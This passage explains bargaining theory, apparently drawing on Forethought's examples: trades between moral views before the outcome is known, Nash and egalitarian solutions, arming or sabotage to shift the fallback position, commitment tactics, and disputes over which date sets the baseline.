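People with different moral views can also trade before they know what will happen. In one of Forethought's examples, a certain moral view has a 10 per cent chance of turning out to be correct. If it does, Ava will value resources 100 times as much, while Ben's valuation will stay the same. Each will have 50 units of resources whatever happens. Ben promises Ava all his units if the view is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected payoff rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's from 50 to 50.4.

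Ben gains very little from these terms, because he would break even at 5.6 units. The Nash solution would give him all 50 of Ava's units if the view turns out to be wrong, so his payoff would be 90 and hers 1,000.

Such trades also have a limited benefit for Ava. In a large market, she could sell everything she would have in the likely case to buy more in the unlikely one. Forethought calculates that this would multiply her expected payoff by about nine. Because the unlikely case has a 10 per cent chance, the factor cannot exceed ten, however much the moral stakes grow.

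A similar trade is possible between one person's conflicting moral views. Suppose someone is equally torn between a view on which all that matters is whether people keep moral rules and one on which all that matters is the total good they do. This person doesn't yet know which of ten positions in society they will have. In nine, they could do 1 unit of good, and in the tenth, as a leader, they could do 11.

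If each view guides half of the person's conduct in every position, the rule-based view's payoff is 5, the equivalent of fully guiding 5 of the 10 positions, and the other view's payoff is 10 of the 20 units of good. If the rule-based view guides the nine ordinary positions and the other view guides the leader, the payoffs are 9 and 11. In the Nash solution, the rule-based view guides 7.5 ordinary positions and the other view guides the leader and the remaining 1.5, for payoffs of 7.5 and 12.5.

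Once the person learns that they are in an ordinary position, the second view has no reason to give up its half, because it gets nothing in return. The person has to decide whether to honour a bargain that the views never made. The answer also depends on what we pretend the views didn't know. If they had bargained before knowing how large the universe is, the second view might have given up all its influence over small worlds to gain control of vast ones. Somebody in a small world would then have to ignore that view completely.

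### Moving the baseline before the talks

If a later deal will depend on the parties' relative strength, each has a reason to build up its strength first. Suppose two states with linear utilities will divide 100 units in proportion to what each has spent on arms. If one spends 25, the other also does best by spending 25, which leaves it with 25 units after costs. Spending 20 would leave it with 24.4, and spending 30 would leave it with 24.5. If both spend 25, they split the 100 units equally and keep 25 each, although they could have had 50 each without arming. A deal made after they arm but before they fight prevents the war, but they have already spent the equivalent of half the 100 units on arms.

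The more a rule rewards a better fallback, the more resources the parties will put into improving theirs. In the earlier cake example, a better fallback raised A's share most under the egalitarian solution. So although that solution always makes early agreement attractive, it may be a poor choice if the parties still have time to improve their fallbacks.

Sabotage gives a party the same advantage. If B evens the odds by secretly damaging A's project, B's share under the Nash solution rises from 39 to 50 per cent. An equilibrium baseline includes the effects of this sabotage, just as it includes the second village's bigger boats. The ability to do harm can also help keep a deal in place. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides would remain vulnerable and have less reason to attack.

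A party can also commit itself before the talks. A leader might publicly promise never to accept less than 60 per cent, so that backing down would be humiliating. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes an earlier model by Vincent Crawford in which only the party itself knows how much backing down would cost. In that model, attempts at commitment can end in disagreement, and if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

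Measuring the baseline at a fixed date in the past removes these incentives, because nothing a party does now can change its position then. With a future date, the parties would still have reason to arm before it arrived. But the parties will disagree about which date to use. Suppose A's chance of winning was 80 per cent five years ago, is 60 per cent today and will be 50 per cent next year. The Nash solution gives A 82 per cent based on the first date, 61 per cent based on the second and 50 per cent based on the third, so A will argue for the earliest date and B for the latest.

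As the odds change, a state can also come to prefer fighting to a split based on an old baseline. Next year, B will have an even chance of winning everything, which it values as much as a certain 25 per cent. It would then rather fight than accept the 18 per cent it would get based on the odds of five years ago. Both states would still prefer a 61:39 split, based on today's odds, to the contest as long as A's chance of winning stays between about 38 and 78 per cent. Outside that range, somebody would have to enforce the split.
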